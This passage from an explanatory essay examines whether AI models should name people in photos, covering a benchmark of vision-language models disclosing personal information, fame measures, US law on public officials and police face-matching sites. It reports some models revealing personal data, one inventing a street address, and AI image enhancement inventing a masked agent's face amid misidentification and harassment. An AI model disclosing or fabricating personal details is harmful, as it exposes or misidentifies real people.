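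The researchers asked for 20 kinds of personal information about every face, for a total of 4,000 questions. Some kinds are visible or often public, such as gender, eye colour, age and name. Others are harder to find, such as a birthplace or home address, and some should never come from a photograph, such as a passport number or bank details. The researchers put every question three times to each of 18 open models with 0.3 to 32 billion parameters.

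They report two measures. The refusal rate is the share of questions that a model declines. The conditional disclosure rate covers only the questions it did not decline:

conditional disclosure rate = answers containing personal information / all answers that were not refusals

Averaged over the 18 models, the conditional disclosure rate was 9.10% for high-visibility people, 8.86% for medium, 5.34% for low and 6.46% for the generated faces. This measure leaves out refusals, so it understates the difference between visibility levels for a model that also refuses more often when people are less visible. For example, according to the software that classified disclosures, Gemma 3 4B answered about 56 of every 100 questions about high-visibility people and disclosed personal information in 21% of those answers, or about 12 disclosures. For low-visibility people, it answered about 29 of every 100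 questions and disclosed personal information in 4.6% of those answers, or about one disclosure.

Few of the models behaved like Gemma. The table gives refusal rates, averaged over three automatic ways of judging what counts as a refusal:

| Model | High | Medium | Low | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 30.0% | 31.0% | 55.6% | 46.8% |
| Qwen3 4B | 40.2% | 41.6% | 66.9% | 54.9% |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 31.3% | 31.4% | 32.7% | 33.7% |
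| Llama 3.2 11B | 88.7% | 88.4% | 87.4% | 87.6% |
| Average of all 18 | 60.6% | 62.4% | 69.0% | 66.4% |

Llama 3.2 refused nearly every question, regardless of who was pictured. LLaVA-1.5 refused about a third of the questions at every level of visibility, and about 26% of its answers contained personal information whether the person was famous or unknown. In 15 of the 18 models, refusals tended to rise as visibility fell, but with only four levels to rank, a single model could easily show such a trend by chance. Qwen models became more likely to refuse with each generation, while InternVL and SmolVLM models became less likely to.

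Shahariar and colleagues explain that an earlier study, PrivQA (2023), found the reverse pattern, with lesser-known people getting weaker protection. PrivQA gave text-only models a person's name and explicit rules about what to protect. In PII-VisBench the model gets no rules and has to work out who the person is, so both findings could be right.

### What the four levels leave unclear

The four groups of photos come from different sources. Most of the high-visibility pictures are from CelebA, a standard research set of celebrity photos, and the rest are from the web. In the medium group, those proportions are reversed. The low group comes from two other collections, one of them of faces from the photo-sharing site Flickr. The researchers generated the zero group with software built around that Flickr set. A model could therefore respond differently to each group because of lighting, cropping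 or the look of a publicity photo, without recognising anyone.

The numbers give some support to this worry. The average refusal rate rises by only 1.8 percentage points between high and medium visibility, where the sources overlap, but by 6.6 between medium and low, where they change completely. Gemma 3 4B refused 55.6% of questions about the low-visibility group and 46.8% of those about the generated faces, though it cannot recognise people who don't exist and is unlikely to recognise many in the low-visibility group. Something other than fame must account for most of that nine-point difference, and it could also account for part of the 25 points between the high and low groups.

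The paper's statistical tests show that the difference between high and low visibility is consistent across the 18 models. But all 18 were tested on the same 200 faces, so the tests cannot rule out that a quirk of the photo collections produced the same difference in every model.

People in the medium level are also more famous than the label suggests. Shahariar and colleagues ranked 100 people by the number of search results for their names and split the list in half, and the most prominent person in the lower half had several million results. The paper gives two different figures for the cut-off, 8,670,000 and 6,870,000. The councillor would rank far below most of that half, but her portrait on the council's website would probably exclude her from the low level. The man at the wedding doesn't fit any level, because a search finds thousands of copies of his picture but little under his name.

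Refusal rates are also a poor guide to what a model can recognise, since two models can refuse about equally often when only one of them recognises most celebrities. Llama 3.2 Vision refused about 88% of the questions in PII-VisBench regardless of who was in the picture, but it named about 85% of the international celebrities in Peinl and Tischler's tests. InternVL3.5 8B also had a nearly flat refusal rate, about 80%, but according to Shahgir and colleagues it is about as bad at recognising celebrities as the larger version.

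The averages include questions that have little to do with naming, such as eye colour, which any model can describe, and US social security numbers, which most models decline to supply. When asked for the person's name, the models refused 47% of the time for high-visibility people and 76% for low-visibility people. This 29-point gap, compared with 8 points overall, is the best evidence in the study that models treat obscure people differently when asked to identify them. The mixture of photo sources also affects this gap.

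Shahariar and colleagues checked a random sample of the disclosures by hand to see whether they were true. Out of 53 name questions at each level of visibility, the models had given the right name five times for high-visibility people, twice for medium and never for low. The difference between five and two is too small to mean much. The zero for low visibility is weaker evidence than it appears. The researchers checked names by searching the web, and they had chosen these people because searches found nothing about them, so they could not have confirmed a correct name.

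So PII-VisBench is better evidence about caution than about recognition. It also covers only open models, most of them small. The paper prints only one example from commercial systems, in which GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro declined to give an address for a generated face, while LLaVA-1.5 13B made up a street address.

### Why wrong names multiply when the right ones are rare

Suppose an assistant may name councillors, and that it is fairly good at recognising them. Most of the names it gives could still be wrong, because councillors are a tiny share of the people in users' photos. The calculation needs three quantities. Let *s* be the share of uploaded faces that belong to people the model should know, *r* the fraction of those people whom it names correctly, and *q* the fraction of everyone else to whom it wrongly gives a name. Then

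share of names that are right = *sr* / (*sr* + (1 − *s*)*q*)

The figures that follow are invented. In the first case, 3,000 of 10,000 uploaded faces belong to film stars and other very famous people. The model names 95% of these correctly, giving 2,850 right names. It also names 2% of the other 7,000 faces, giving 140 wrong names. About 95% of the 2,990 names are therefore right.

Now suppose that the people the model should recognise are councillors, who make up 100 of the 10,000 faces, and that it correctly names 60 of them. If it still gives wrong names to 2% of the other 9,900 faces, that adds 198 wrong names, and only about 23% of all the names it gives are right.

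Recognising more councillors would help little. If the model learned to name 95 of the 100, the share of right names would rise only to 32%. To bring that share back to 95% while recognising 60 councillors, the model could give a wrong name to only about three of the 9,900 other people, or roughly one in 3,100 instead of one in 50.

The formula slightly overestimates the share of right names because it ignores known people who get the wrong name, as Messi did. If the model in the first example gave a wrong name to every star it failed to recognise, the share would drop from 95% to 91%. In the second example, the same assumption would lower it from 23% to 20%.

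None of the tests supplies a good value for *q*. Hintersdorf and colleagues report a false-alarm rate of under 1.8%, but it counts lucky correct names rather than wrong ones, so it can't be used to support the 2% in the example. PII-VisBench gives a rough upper limit for the models it tested. Those models refused 76% of name questions about low-visibility people, so they gave a name at most 24% of the time, and some of the remaining answers may have contained no name. With *q* at 24%, the share of right names would be 63% in the film-star example and about 2% in the councillor example. A well-trained commercial assistant should do much better, but its maker would have to measure *q* on photos of ordinary people to know.

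A developer can lower *q* by having the model give a name only when its confidence is very high, but the model will then more often fail to name people it can recognise. Suppose a stricter standard cuts the number of councillors it names from 60 to 30 and the number of wrong names from 198 to five. About 86% of its names would then be right, but residents who asked about the other 70 councillors would get no name.

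## How can fame be measured, and how fast does it fade?

A developer who wants an assistant to name councillors but not passers-by needs a way to measure how well known a person is. *Only 15 Minutes?* (van de Rijt, Shor and colleagues, 2013) describes fame as a continuum from people known only to their family and friends to people known all over the world, with local politicians somewhere in between. Graded fame is the view that being publicly known is a matter of degree, audience and role. An assistant must still either name a person or not, so its developer has to choose a measure of fame and set a threshold.

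### What the usual measures count

Researchers often pick a measure of fame without checking it against anyone's judgement. Ramirez and Hagen (2018), in *The quantitative measure and statistical distribution of fame*, did check. They took 20 famous people who had recently died, gave 50 students at the University of Florida pairs of their names, and asked which of the two each student knew more about. From 1,679 answers they calculated a rating *p* for each person, such that

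P(a student picks A over B) = *p*(A) / (*p*(A) + *p*(B))

The 20 ratings add up to one. Muhammad Ali had the highest, 0.18, and Afeni Shakur, an activist and the mother of the rapper Tupac Shakur, had the lowest, 0.0029. The formula therefore predicts that students would pick Ali over her about 98% of the time.

The number of Google results for a name matched these ratings poorly. Alan Rickman, the actor, had a rating of 0.057 and 585,000 results, while Keith Emerson, a rock keyboard player, had a rating of 0.0041 and 4.37 million results. Prince had 768 million, presumably because "prince" is also an ordinary word. A councillor called Mary Smith would also get a high count, because many people share her name. Shahariar and colleagues used search results to separate high-visibility people from medium-visibility ones in PII-VisBench, so some of those people may be in the wrong group.

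Wikipedia page views have a different fault, because they measure curiosity. Afeni Shakur's page had more views than Fidel Castro's (128,852 against 110,573), although the students' rating for Castro was nearly 60 times hers. *Temporal evolution of notoriety of Wikipedia pages with origin in social networks* (2017) suggests why. When each was in the news, readers looked up the actor John Hurt much more than Meryl Streep, probably because they already knew who Streep was. If the film star's sister had a page, it could get a burst of views after every red carpet for the same reason. Edit counts matched the students' ratings more closely. The three highest-rated people had the most edits, and the two lowest-rated had the fewest.

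Whether someone has a Wikipedia article is easier to check, and OpenAI's researcher used it in 2023 as her example of a public figure. But volunteer editors decide who gets an article, with a special rule for people known for only one event, and articles remain after readers lose interest. Counting the languages in which a person has an article gives a scale rather than a yes or no. Yu, Ronen and colleagues (2016), in *Pantheon 1.0, a manually verified dataset of globally famous biographies*, found 11,341 people with articles in more than 25 languages and built an index that combines the number of languages with page views and the time since the person's birth. The index works for comparing Mozart with Pelé, but it can't distinguish a councillor from a dentist, because both score zero.

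Ramirez and Hagen decided against follower counts, which they grouped with measures that don't apply to everyone, favour some professions or depend on gatekeepers. The councillor may have no account and still be known all over town. Many of the baker's 8,000 followers may know only the name of her shop and what her sourdough looks like.

News mentions exist even for people who never go online. Van de Rijt and colleagues counted how many articles mentioned each name per year in about 2,200 English-language newspapers and other news sites. They acknowledge that coverage varies with ethnicity, gender and religion in ways that don't always reflect how well known people are, and that newspapers can miss people like the baker, whose audience is elsewhere. They also couldn't distinguish people who shared a name, so they repeated the analysis with only the names that census figures suggested at most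 one American would have. These made up 71% of their sample, and the results hardly changed.

None of these measures works for the man asleep at the wedding, because they all start from a name and his picture spread without one. A system that looked up his fame before deciding whether to name him would find almost none, which happens to protect him. If a newspaper published a single article identifying him, a search for the picture could then find his name, but his score would still be tiny.

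### Meta's line at a million followers

Meta's *Bullying and Harassment* policy for Facebook, Instagram and Threads uses several of these measures to define public figures. The definition covers state and national government officials, candidates for those offices, people with over a million fans or followers on social media, and people who receive substantial news coverage. It governs what users may write about someone, not whether software may name a face. Meta removes fewer attacks on public figures to leave room for criticism of them.

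Town officials are not on the list, and a few items a year in a local paper hardly amount to substantial news coverage, although Meta gives no number. The councillor is therefore probably a private individual under this policy, but probably not under American defamation law. The baker has less than 1% of the followers she would need. The policy has no category for relatives, so the film star's sister is private unless she receives enough coverage of her own.

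Meta also has a group called limited scope public figures, which includes people known mainly for their activism or journalism and people who become famous "through involuntary means", like the man at the wedding. Meta would remove a post that ranked him by his looks or made claims about his sex life, just as it would for a private adult. A private adult can also report a post that curses at them or attacks their character and have Meta remove it. People in the limited group have that protection only if they are under 18. Meta thus places an adult who never asked for fame between a private person and a film star, but closer to the private person.

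Facebook's *Definition of Public Figures* (2021), a review of its policy at the time, put the follower threshold at 100,000 and listed as one drawback that there was "no documented rationale" for the number. The old definition also counted every employee of a news agency as public, however obscure. Meta has since raised the threshold to a million, and the current policy does not explain that number either. The higher threshold alone moved someone with 300,000 followers and little news coverage from public to private.

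According to KnowTechie's *Facebook thinks it’s fine for users to wish death upon public figures*, the old rule also counted as public anyone named in the title, subtitle or preview of at least five news items in the past two years. Someone could therefore lose public status automatically once the coverage stopped. "Substantial news coverage" has no set number or time limit, which gives Meta's reviewers more freedom and makes their decisions harder for others to predict.

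Facebook's *Advancing Our Policies on Online Bullying and Harassment* (2021) gave journalists and human rights defenders the protections that other involuntary public figures already had. The company would not publish a list of those other figures and said it assessed them case by case, NDTV reported. A platform can work this way when it has a complaint to review and staff to read it, but an assistant has to decide within seconds, usually without knowing how the person became famous.

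### Microsoft's million celebrities

A list with a vague definition of fame can grow very large. In 2016 Microsoft published MS-Celeb-1M, a dataset for training face recognition software, with about 10 million images of nearly 100,000 people. A separate target list had a million names, and Microsoft encouraged researchers to collect pictures of the people on it. Harvey (2021), in *Microsoft Celeb*, reports that most of the people with images were British and American actors. Others were journalists, artists, musicians, activists, policy makers, writers and academics who needed to be online for their work. Some were critics of surveillance. The dataset had 104 images of the film-maker Laura Poitras, and the target list included Shoshana Zuboff, the academic who wrote *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*.

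Harvey searched the Wikipedia descriptions attached to the names for the word "journalist" and found 798 people with a total of 69,219 face images. They make up under 1% of the people in the dataset, and some may be television presenters whom anyone would call famous. Harvey also campaigns against such collections, but he published the list of names, so readers can check his description. It is also hard to see how most newspaper reporters could count as celebrities in the usual sense, since having their names printed above articles doesn't make their faces public.

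After Harvey's research and a Financial Times investigation, Microsoft took the dataset's website down in the spring of 2019. It told the newspaper that the site was for academic purposes and that the employee who ran it had left, according to Fortune (2019). By then other researchers and companies had copies. Someone put the files on a file-sharing network that June, and a competition scheduled for October 2019 offered its entrants cropped faces from the dataset. A person wrongly included as a celebrity in 2016 would have remained in those copies even if Microsoft had agreed that she wasn't one.

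### Known to whom?

Suppose that 6,000 people know who the councillor is, and that they all live in her town of 20,000. How famous she is then depends on the population used for the comparison:

share who know her in the town = 6,000 / 20,000 = 30%

share who know her in a country of 330 million = 6,000 / 330,000,000 ≈ 0.002%

Both figures are correct. Nearly one in three people at a council meeting could name her without help, but almost no one else in the country knows who she is.

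The baker has a larger audience, with 8,000 followers, but they may live anywhere. If 1,000 of them live in a town the size of the councillor's, 5% of its residents know her, so she is much less likely than the councillor to be recognised in the street, even though more people know her overall. A follower threshold misses this difference because it counts followers regardless of where they live. It is also harder to reach in a small country. Iceland has fewer than 400,000 inhabitants, so nobody there could reach Meta's threshold of one million with Icelandic followers alone.

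Fame also depends on language and culture. Ramirez and Hagen define it as how well known someone is to a particular population at a particular time. In their study, the Florida students rated Juan Gabriel, a Mexican singer famous throughout Latin America, at 0.012, about the same as the martial arts fighter Kimbo Slice. Students in Mexico City would surely have rated Juan Gabriel differently. Similarly, the German celebrities whom Peinl and Tischler's models failed to recognise were poorly represented in the training data.

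An assistant could compare a person with the population around the user, but it would have to know where the user is. Knowing the location would improve its estimate of the councillor's fame, but wouldn't reveal whether the user is a resident asking about a speaker at a meeting or a man who has followed her home from it. Both belong to her audience. The 30% also doesn't measure how much she matters to the town, since the other 70% live under the decisions she votes on.

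### A week in the news

Fame also depends on when someone measures it. *Your Two Weeks of Fame and Your Grandmother's* (Cook, Das Sarma and colleagues, 2012) tested the common belief that public attention has become shorter. The study drew on more than 60 million English-language articles from Google's news archive and covered the years 1895 to 2010. Software picked out personal names, and the researchers sampled about the same number of articles from every month so that the larger volume of recent news would not make modern fame look longer.

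"Your Two Weeks of Fame and Your Grandmother's" measured each person's time in the news in two ways. The spike method starts with the week in which a name appeared most often and extends in both directions until the rate falls below a tenth of that peak. The continuity method finds the longest stretch in which the name never went seven days without a mention. For Marilyn Monroe, the continuity method gives February 1952 to November 1961, most of her career, while the spike method gives six weeks in the summer of 1962, around her death.

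The median was seven days by both methods, and it stayed at seven days for the whole period. The researchers had expected a decline. People at the top of the scale lasted longer, and from the 1940s onwards their time in the news grew. These are the results of the continuity method, in days:

| Names | Peak years | Median | 90th percentile | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1945–9 | 7 | 16 | 53 |
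| All | 2005–9 | 7 | 21 | 101 |
| Among the 1,000 most mentioned in some year | 1945–9 | 27 | 66 | 211 |
| Among the 1,000 most mentioned in some year | 2005–9 | 87 | 229 | 649 |

The figures in the lower half of the table rise partly because the archive grew, and the top 1,000 names from a larger pool are a more select group. Cook and colleagues therefore repeated the measurement with the top 0.1% of names in each year, and the median still rose, from 57 days to 113.

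The half-life of attention is the time in which public attention to a person falls by half. If attention drops to a tenth over a seven-day duration, falling by the same proportion each day, it halves more than three times, so its half-life is about two days. This conversion is rough because the spike method works in whole weeks.

The method suits people who were briefly in the news better than it suits the councillor. The researchers discarded names with fewer than ten mentions, and she might not reach ten in the sampled articles. If she did, mentions every month or two for 12 years would be too far apart to count as continuous. The continuity method would then count at most a few days around her busiest week, even though she could be a familiar figure in the town for all 12 years. The study also records only one long or intense period per name, so it doesn't show how often people return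 to the news after dropping out of it.

### Why famous names stay famous

Van de Rijt and colleagues followed names from year to year and found that fame was much more stable than the seven-day median suggests, but only for the most famous people. A person with a handful of mentions typically appeared in, for example, seven articles in the first year, five in the second and none in the next two. A very famous person might appear in 1,050 articles, then 1,250, 500 and 1,200, so the count varies but the person stays in the news.

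Among names with at least 100 mentions in 2008, 96% of the coverage went to people who had already been in the news at least three years earlier. Newcomers therefore received very little of the attention at the top. That could be true even if many of them failed to stay there, so the figure doesn't mean that a person who becomes famous has a 96% chance of remaining famous.

To study newcomers, van de Rijt and colleagues used older archives from 13 American newspapers. They picked names that had not appeared between 1977 and 1991, first appeared before 1999, and could then be followed for a decade. People mentioned by one to four of the newspapers received nearly all their coverage in the first year, while those mentioned by eight or more were typically still gaining coverage years later. This comparison is partly circular, because someone who stays in the news for ten years has more chances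 to appear in an eighth newspaper. The researchers report the same broad pattern when they grouped people by the amount of coverage in their busiest year, quarter or month.

Van de Rijt and colleagues argue that an event brings someone to public attention, and most people disappear from the news when the event does. A few become interesting in their own right, so whatever they do next is news, and the coverage makes them better known still. The researchers list a YouTube video among the events that usually bring only passing fame, so they would probably expect the man at the wedding to be forgotten. The councillor will keep appearing in the local paper because of her office until she leaves it, but their data group such people with those who are in the news for only a week, near the bottom of the scale.

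Books preserve names for longer than newspapers do. Michel and colleagues (2011) tracked the rise and fall of people's fame by counting how often their names occurred in Google's digitised books. The collection contained 5,195,769 books, about 4% of all those ever published, according to *Exploring the Possibility of Peak Individualism, Humanity's Existential Crisis*. However, *Characterizing the Google Books Corpus* found that scientific and medical writing took up a growing part of the English collection in the later 20th century, so a singer's share of all the words could fall even if interest in her had not. None of the four people in between is likely to appear in enough books for the method to work.

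### A curve in two parts

Studies of collective memory often divide it into two kinds. Communicative memory is the part that people keep alive by talking, and it fades quickly. Cultural memory rests on records such as books, articles and archived pages, and fades slowly. Researchers have combined the two in a single curve, whose terms *The rising of collective forgetting and cultural selectivity in inventors and physicists* (2020) sets out:

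*S*(*t*) = *N* / (*p* + *r* − *q*) × [ (*p* − *q*) · e^(−(*p* + *r*)*t*) + *r* · e^(−*qt*) ]

*S*(*t*) is the attention that remains after time *t*, and *N* is the attention at the start, when all of it is talk. Talk dies out without leaving a record at rate *p*, and turns into records at rate *r*, as when a journalist writes up a widely shared joke. The records lose their readers at rate *q*. This *p* is unrelated to the students' ratings.

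The first term in the square brackets shrinks at the combined rate *p* + *r*, because talk can either die out or become a record. The second term shrinks at the much lower rate *q*. Each term's half-life is 0.693 divided by its rate. On a graph, attention drops steeply and then flattens into a long tail. If nobody makes a record, *r* is zero, so the second term vanishes and there is no tail.

An invented example shows how much a small tail matters. Suppose that the wedding picture drew 10 million views on its first day and that attention to it fell with a half-life of three days. The time that attention takes to fall from one level to another is

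time = half-life × log₂(starting level / final level)

If attention halves every 3 days, it takes about 40 days, or 13.3 halvings, to fall from 10 million views a day to 1,000. But if 1% of the starting attention, or 100,000 views a day, fades with a half-life of one year, that part takes about 6.6 years to fall to 1,000.

| Time since the peak | Views a day if everything fades fast | Views a day if 1% fades slowly |
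|---|---|---|
| 0 days | 10,000,000 | 10,000,000 |
| 10 days | 992,000 | 1,080,000 |
| 20 days | 98,000 | 194,000 |
| 40 days | 970 | 94,000 |
| 1 year | less than 1 | 50,000 |
| 6.6 years | less than 1 | 1,000 |

For the first ten days, the two columns are too close for anyone watching the picture spread to tell which one it would follow. By day 20, the slow part accounts for half the views. Over the picture's whole life, the slow part accounts for about 53 million views and the fast part for 43 million, even though the fast part started out 99 times as large. Ten years on, about 100 people a day would still be looking at the man in the chair.

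In the full formula, talk in this example dies out at about 0.229 a day and turns into records at about 0.0023 a day, so about 1% of it ends up as a record. How long the tail lasts depends on that share and on how long people keep reading the records, so measuring the first rush of attention very precisely would not help much in predicting the tail's length.

Real data support the general shape more than any particular numbers. *Postmortem memory of public figures in news and social media* (2021) tracked mentions of 2,362 public figures after their deaths. It treated those mentions as a constant level of cultural memory over the 400 days studied, plus a burst of talk. On average, the burst fell below the constant level after 14 days in the news and 18 days on Twitter. After about a month, the burst made up only a quarter of the total.

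They described the burst with a power law, in which attention is proportional to *t*^(−*b*), and found *b* to be 1.34 in the news. A power law has no fixed half-life, because each halving takes longer than the one before. With that value, attention in the burst halves between day 1 and about day 1.7, but attention on day 10 doesn't halve until about day 17. A company that estimated a half-life from the first weekend would expect people to forget someone far sooner than they do.

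Wikipedia page views follow a similar pattern. *Temporal evolution of notoriety of Wikipedia pages with origin in social networks* found that, in the few cases it examined, views fell sharply for seven to ten days after a burst of fame, then stabilised above their earlier level. When Carrie Fisher and George Michael died, views of their pages rose about 200-fold and settled at two to three times the old level. Both already had large audiences and many records for new readers to find. A private person's starting level would be close to zero, so doubling or tripling it might still leave almost no views.

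The researchers who proposed the two-part curve fitted it to much longer-term data on citations of scientific papers and patents, and on online attention to songs, films and athletes. For tennis players, basketball players and Olympic medallists, talk remained the larger source of attention for roughly 15 to 30 years. But the researchers compared a single year's Wikipedia views of older and younger athletes rather than following anyone over time, and all the athletes had been among the best in the world. *A two-phase model of collective memory decay with a dynamical switching point* (2022) argues that such a model of yearly change does not apply from day to day, and proposes a separate one for daily attention. The three-day and one-year half-lives in the example are therefore assumptions, not estimates for a real viral picture.

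All of these curves describe averages over many people. *The rising of collective forgetting and cultural selectivity in inventors and physicists* treats the moment when any one item comes back to mind as random. If someone reposts the wedding picture on its tenth anniversary, it could draw millions of views again within a day. A rule that ended permission to name a person once attention had faded would also have to cover the man's second week of fame.

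## Should a model name local officials and police officers?

A threshold based on fame would leave most local councillors and police officers unnamed, but the case for naming them rests on their power. A councillor's vote helps decide where a new school goes, which affects everyone in town. Residents who want to challenge a decision like that, or vote out the people who made it, need to know who those people are. The same argument applies to a police officer, who may stop, search or arrest strangers.

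### The manager of a county ski resort

American courts have had to decide how far down the ranks of public employees this reasoning applies. The leading test comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Rosenblatt v. Baer* (1966). Baer had run a county recreation area in New Hampshire, mainly a ski resort, until the county dismissed him in 1959. About six months later Rosenblatt, an unpaid columnist for a local newspaper, wrote that the resort was taking in far more money under its new managers, and asked what had happened to the money the year before. The column didn't mention Baer, but he sued for libel and a jury awarded him $31,500.

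The Supreme Court overturned the award, partly because the trial judge had let the jury find for Baer without evidence that readers took the column to be about him in particular. It also considered whether someone in his job was a public official, who would have to prove actual malice. The term covers at least those government employees who have, or seem to the public to have, "substantial responsibility for or control over the conduct of governmental ...". The position must be important enough that the public cares who holds it and how well they do the job, more than it does for government employees in general. It didn't matter that only local people cared about the resort, since they were the newspaper's readers. The Court left the trial judge to decide whether Baer met the test.

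In a footnote, the Court considered a night watchman accused of stealing state secrets. People would be curious about him, but only because of the accusation. The Court said this was not enough, and that the position has to invite scrutiny apart from the charge. Justice William Douglas thought the line unworkable. If the aim was free discussion of public issues, he saw no way to leave out the watchman, the file clerk or the typist. He would have asked whether the issue was public instead of how senior the person was.

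State courts have repeatedly counted police officers as public officials, including those of the lowest rank. In Massachusetts, a jury had awarded an officer $156,000 against a man who criticised him. According to the ACLU's *Massachusetts Court Ruling Protects Citizen Critics From Police Libel Lawsuits*, the state's highest court classed even patrol officers as public officials because of their broad powers, the potential for abuse, and their visibility in a community. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, the court acknowledged that patrol officers don't set policy, but they do exercise the power of the state.

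Police officers can count as public officials even in small towns. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Supreme Court dismisses police officer's defamation lawsuit* (2004) describes an officer in Woodcliff Lake, New Jersey, who sued a resident for accusing him of perjury in a homemade newsletter. The state's supreme court treated him as a public official and unanimously ruled against him. In *Hall v. Rogers* (1985), the Rhode Island Supreme Court treated a police sergeant and his son, a special police officer, as public officials.

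Courts disagree about whether teachers are public officials. Virginia's supreme court held in 1987 that a teacher was not one, and Connecticut's held in 1992 that a teacher was. Both views are easy to understand, because teachers have daily authority over other people's children but seldom control what the school system does. Junior office staff usually don't count as public officials. The US Supreme Court said in *Hutchinson v. Proxmire* (1979) that the category cannot include every public employee.

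### The office and the setting

A developer could borrow some of the reasoning in these cases, starting with the watchman, though none of them authorizes software to name a face. Whether a model may name someone should depend on the job they held before the photo attracted attention. Otherwise, any accusation that spread widely enough would make its target a public figure.

Rudy Giuliani, then a lawyer for Donald Trump, falsely claimed that two election workers in Georgia had helped steal the 2020 election, and a jury found in their favour in 2023. One of them had to leave her home. She said she would always have to be careful about whom she told her name, according to KIRO 7's *‘We’re not going to shy away from it’*. A model that treated public interest as permission to name people would have given her name to anyone who believed the accusation and had her picture. It would have withheld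 her name under a rule based on office, because a junior election worker does not control how the state runs its elections.

The malice rule is also limited to statements about official conduct, and a naming rule could have a similar limit. The model could name the councillor in a photo of her speaking at a public meeting, since that helps residents hold her to account. It could decline to name her in a stranger's photo of her at a playground, because he would learn nothing about the council from her name and could use it to find out where her daughter goes to school. OpenAI's Model Spec similarly has the model give out the contact details of a mayor's office but not his mobile number.

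Limiting naming to official settings would also prevent many wrong names. In the earlier invented example, a model correctly named 60% of councillors and gave a wrong name to 2% of everyone else, but only 23% of its names were right because so few of the faces belonged to councillors. If the same model named councillors only in photos of the platform at council meetings, and 60 of every 100 faces in those photos belonged to councillors, it would give on average 36 right names and 0.8 wrong ones per 100 faces. About 98% of its names would then be right. This improvement would come from the higher share of councillors among the faces, with no change in the model's ability to recognise them.

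The model still has to judge the setting correctly. A resident who speaks at a council meeting is in the same room as the councillors but holds no office, so the rule should distinguish the people on the platform from those who address them.

What officials do off duty can also matter to the public. Suppose someone photographs the councillor having dinner with a builder a week before she votes on his planning application. The setting is private, so the model would decline to name her, even though voters would want to know about the dinner. In *Garrison v. Louisiana* (1964), the Supreme Court accepted that anything touching on an official's fitness for office can be relevant. But a model can't tell that dinner from one with her brother. Someone who already suspects her can compare the photo with her portrait on the council's website, so a refusal would delay the story but not stop it.

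### Tools that match faces to officials

The New York Times has already built a tool that identifies members of Congress by face. In early 2017 Jennifer Steinhauer, who had covered Congress for the newspaper, tweeted that she wanted "Shazam, but for House members faces" (Shazam is an app that names a song from a short recording). The newspaper's interactive news team took up the idea, and in June 2018 Price's *Facial Recognition Technology* drew attention to the newspaper's account of the tool. Congress has 535 members, and special elections keep changing its membership. Even a reporter with ten years' experience there can have trouble telling which member she has just spoken to, according to the extract in beSpacific's *How The New York Times Uses Software To Recognize Members of Congress*. The team at first thought the project too hard because just collecting photos of every member would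 be a huge job, according to Desormeaux's *Cómo el New York Times utiliza software para reconocer a los miembros*.

The tools of 2025 targeted people with less power and more reason to stay unnamed. That June, during protests in Los Angeles against immigration raids, the artist Kyle McDonald launched a website that identifies the city's police officers. The site compares an uploaded photo with more than 9,000 police headshots and returns a name and badge number. 404 Media's *‘FuckLAPD.com’ Lets Anyone Use Facial Recognition to Instantly Identify Cops* reports that McDonald got the headshots through public records requests. The site's stated purpose is to identify officers who cover their badges. McDonald also relaunched a similar tool for employees of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the federal agency that arrests and deports immigrants, according to 404 Media's *This Site Unmasks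 Cops With Facial Recognition*.

The Los Angeles site uses a closed list, and everyone on it has worked for the police. It can still name officers who are off duty, because the software compares only faces. An officer photographed at his son's football match gets the same result as one photographed swinging a baton. TRT World's *Face to badge* (2025) notes that the list also contains retired officers.

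A longer list also produces more false matches. If *f* is the chance that a stranger's photo wrongly matches any one face on the list, and the list has *N* faces, then

chance that a stranger matches someone = 1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*

This treats the comparisons as independent, which is only roughly true. The table assumes that *f* is one in 100,000, an invented figure.

| List | Faces | Chance that a stranger matches someone |
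|---|---|---|
| A town council | 9 | 0.009% |
| Congress | 535 | 0.5% |
| Los Angeles police headshots | 9,000 | 8.6% |

At that rate, the site would misidentify about one in 12 bystanders in uploaded photos as a Los Angeles police officer. The site's makers could require closer matches, but the site would then miss more of the real officers. *Amazon's Face Recognition Falsely Matched 28 Members of Congress With Mugshots* (Snow, 2018) describes a test in which the ACLU, a civil liberties group, compared photos of members of Congress with a large database of arrest photos. Amazon's Rekognition software wrongly matched 28 of the members, or about 5%. The number of false matches depends heavily on how close a match the tester requires, so the same software could produce a higher or lower rate at a different setting.

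### The dispute over masked agents

During the immigration raids of 2025 and 2026, many ICE agents covered their faces. McDonald argues that such people should be identified because the public deserves to know who is using force against it, even when an officer hides his badge. Without a name or number, someone an agent has injured may not know whom to complain about or sue. Passers-by also can't easily tell a masked agent from a criminal pretending to be one.

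The Department of Homeland Security, which runs ICE, says that masks protect agents and their families from attack and from doxing, which means publishing someone's private details so that others can harass them. The danger is real, since law enforcement officers are among the most frequent targets in a collection of reported threats against public servants compiled by the Impact Project and the Public Service Alliance. A visible badge number would partly meet both concerns, because it would let a court or complaints body identify an agent without giving his name to everyone who sees a video. But it depends on the agent wearing the number and the agency being willing to investigate, and the people building face-matching tools doubt both.

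California passed a law in September 2025 that bars most law enforcement officers, including federal agents, from covering their faces on duty, with some exceptions. The federal government sued, and in February 2026 a federal judge temporarily blocked the ban for federal agents because the law exempted California's state police and so discriminated against the federal government.

On 7 January 2026, an ICE agent shot and killed Renee Good, aged 37, in Minneapolis. He was masked in witnesses' videos, so users of X asked its chatbot, Grok, to "unmask" him. That evening, an invented face that appeared to come from Grok began to circulate along with a name. By the next morning, people were directing their anger at at least two men who had that name but no connection with the shooting. NPR's *AI images and internet rumors spread confusion about ICE agent* (2026) reports that one of them, who owned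 a shop in another state, woke to find his business's Facebook page under attack.

The source of the name is unclear, so there is no basis for blaming Grok for it. But journalists soon identified the agent, and his face did not match the generated one, according to the Minnesota Star Tribune's *AI image of Alex Pretti's killing is the latest altered photo*. Hany Farid, who studies digital images at the University of California, Berkeley, told NPR that AI enhancement tends to invent facial details. An enhanced face can therefore look clear but be useless for identifying anyone.

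That clarity is dangerous when combined with a face search. According to McDonald's site, blurry photos won't match, but an invented face is sharp, so it would pass a check for blur and could match a real person who resembles it. A rule against naming people would not have prevented what happened in Minneapolis either, because a model can follow that rule and still draw a face that leads other people to the wrong name. To prevent that, a developer would have to treat "show me what he looks like under the mask" as a request to identify someone.

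### Would naming lead to more threats?

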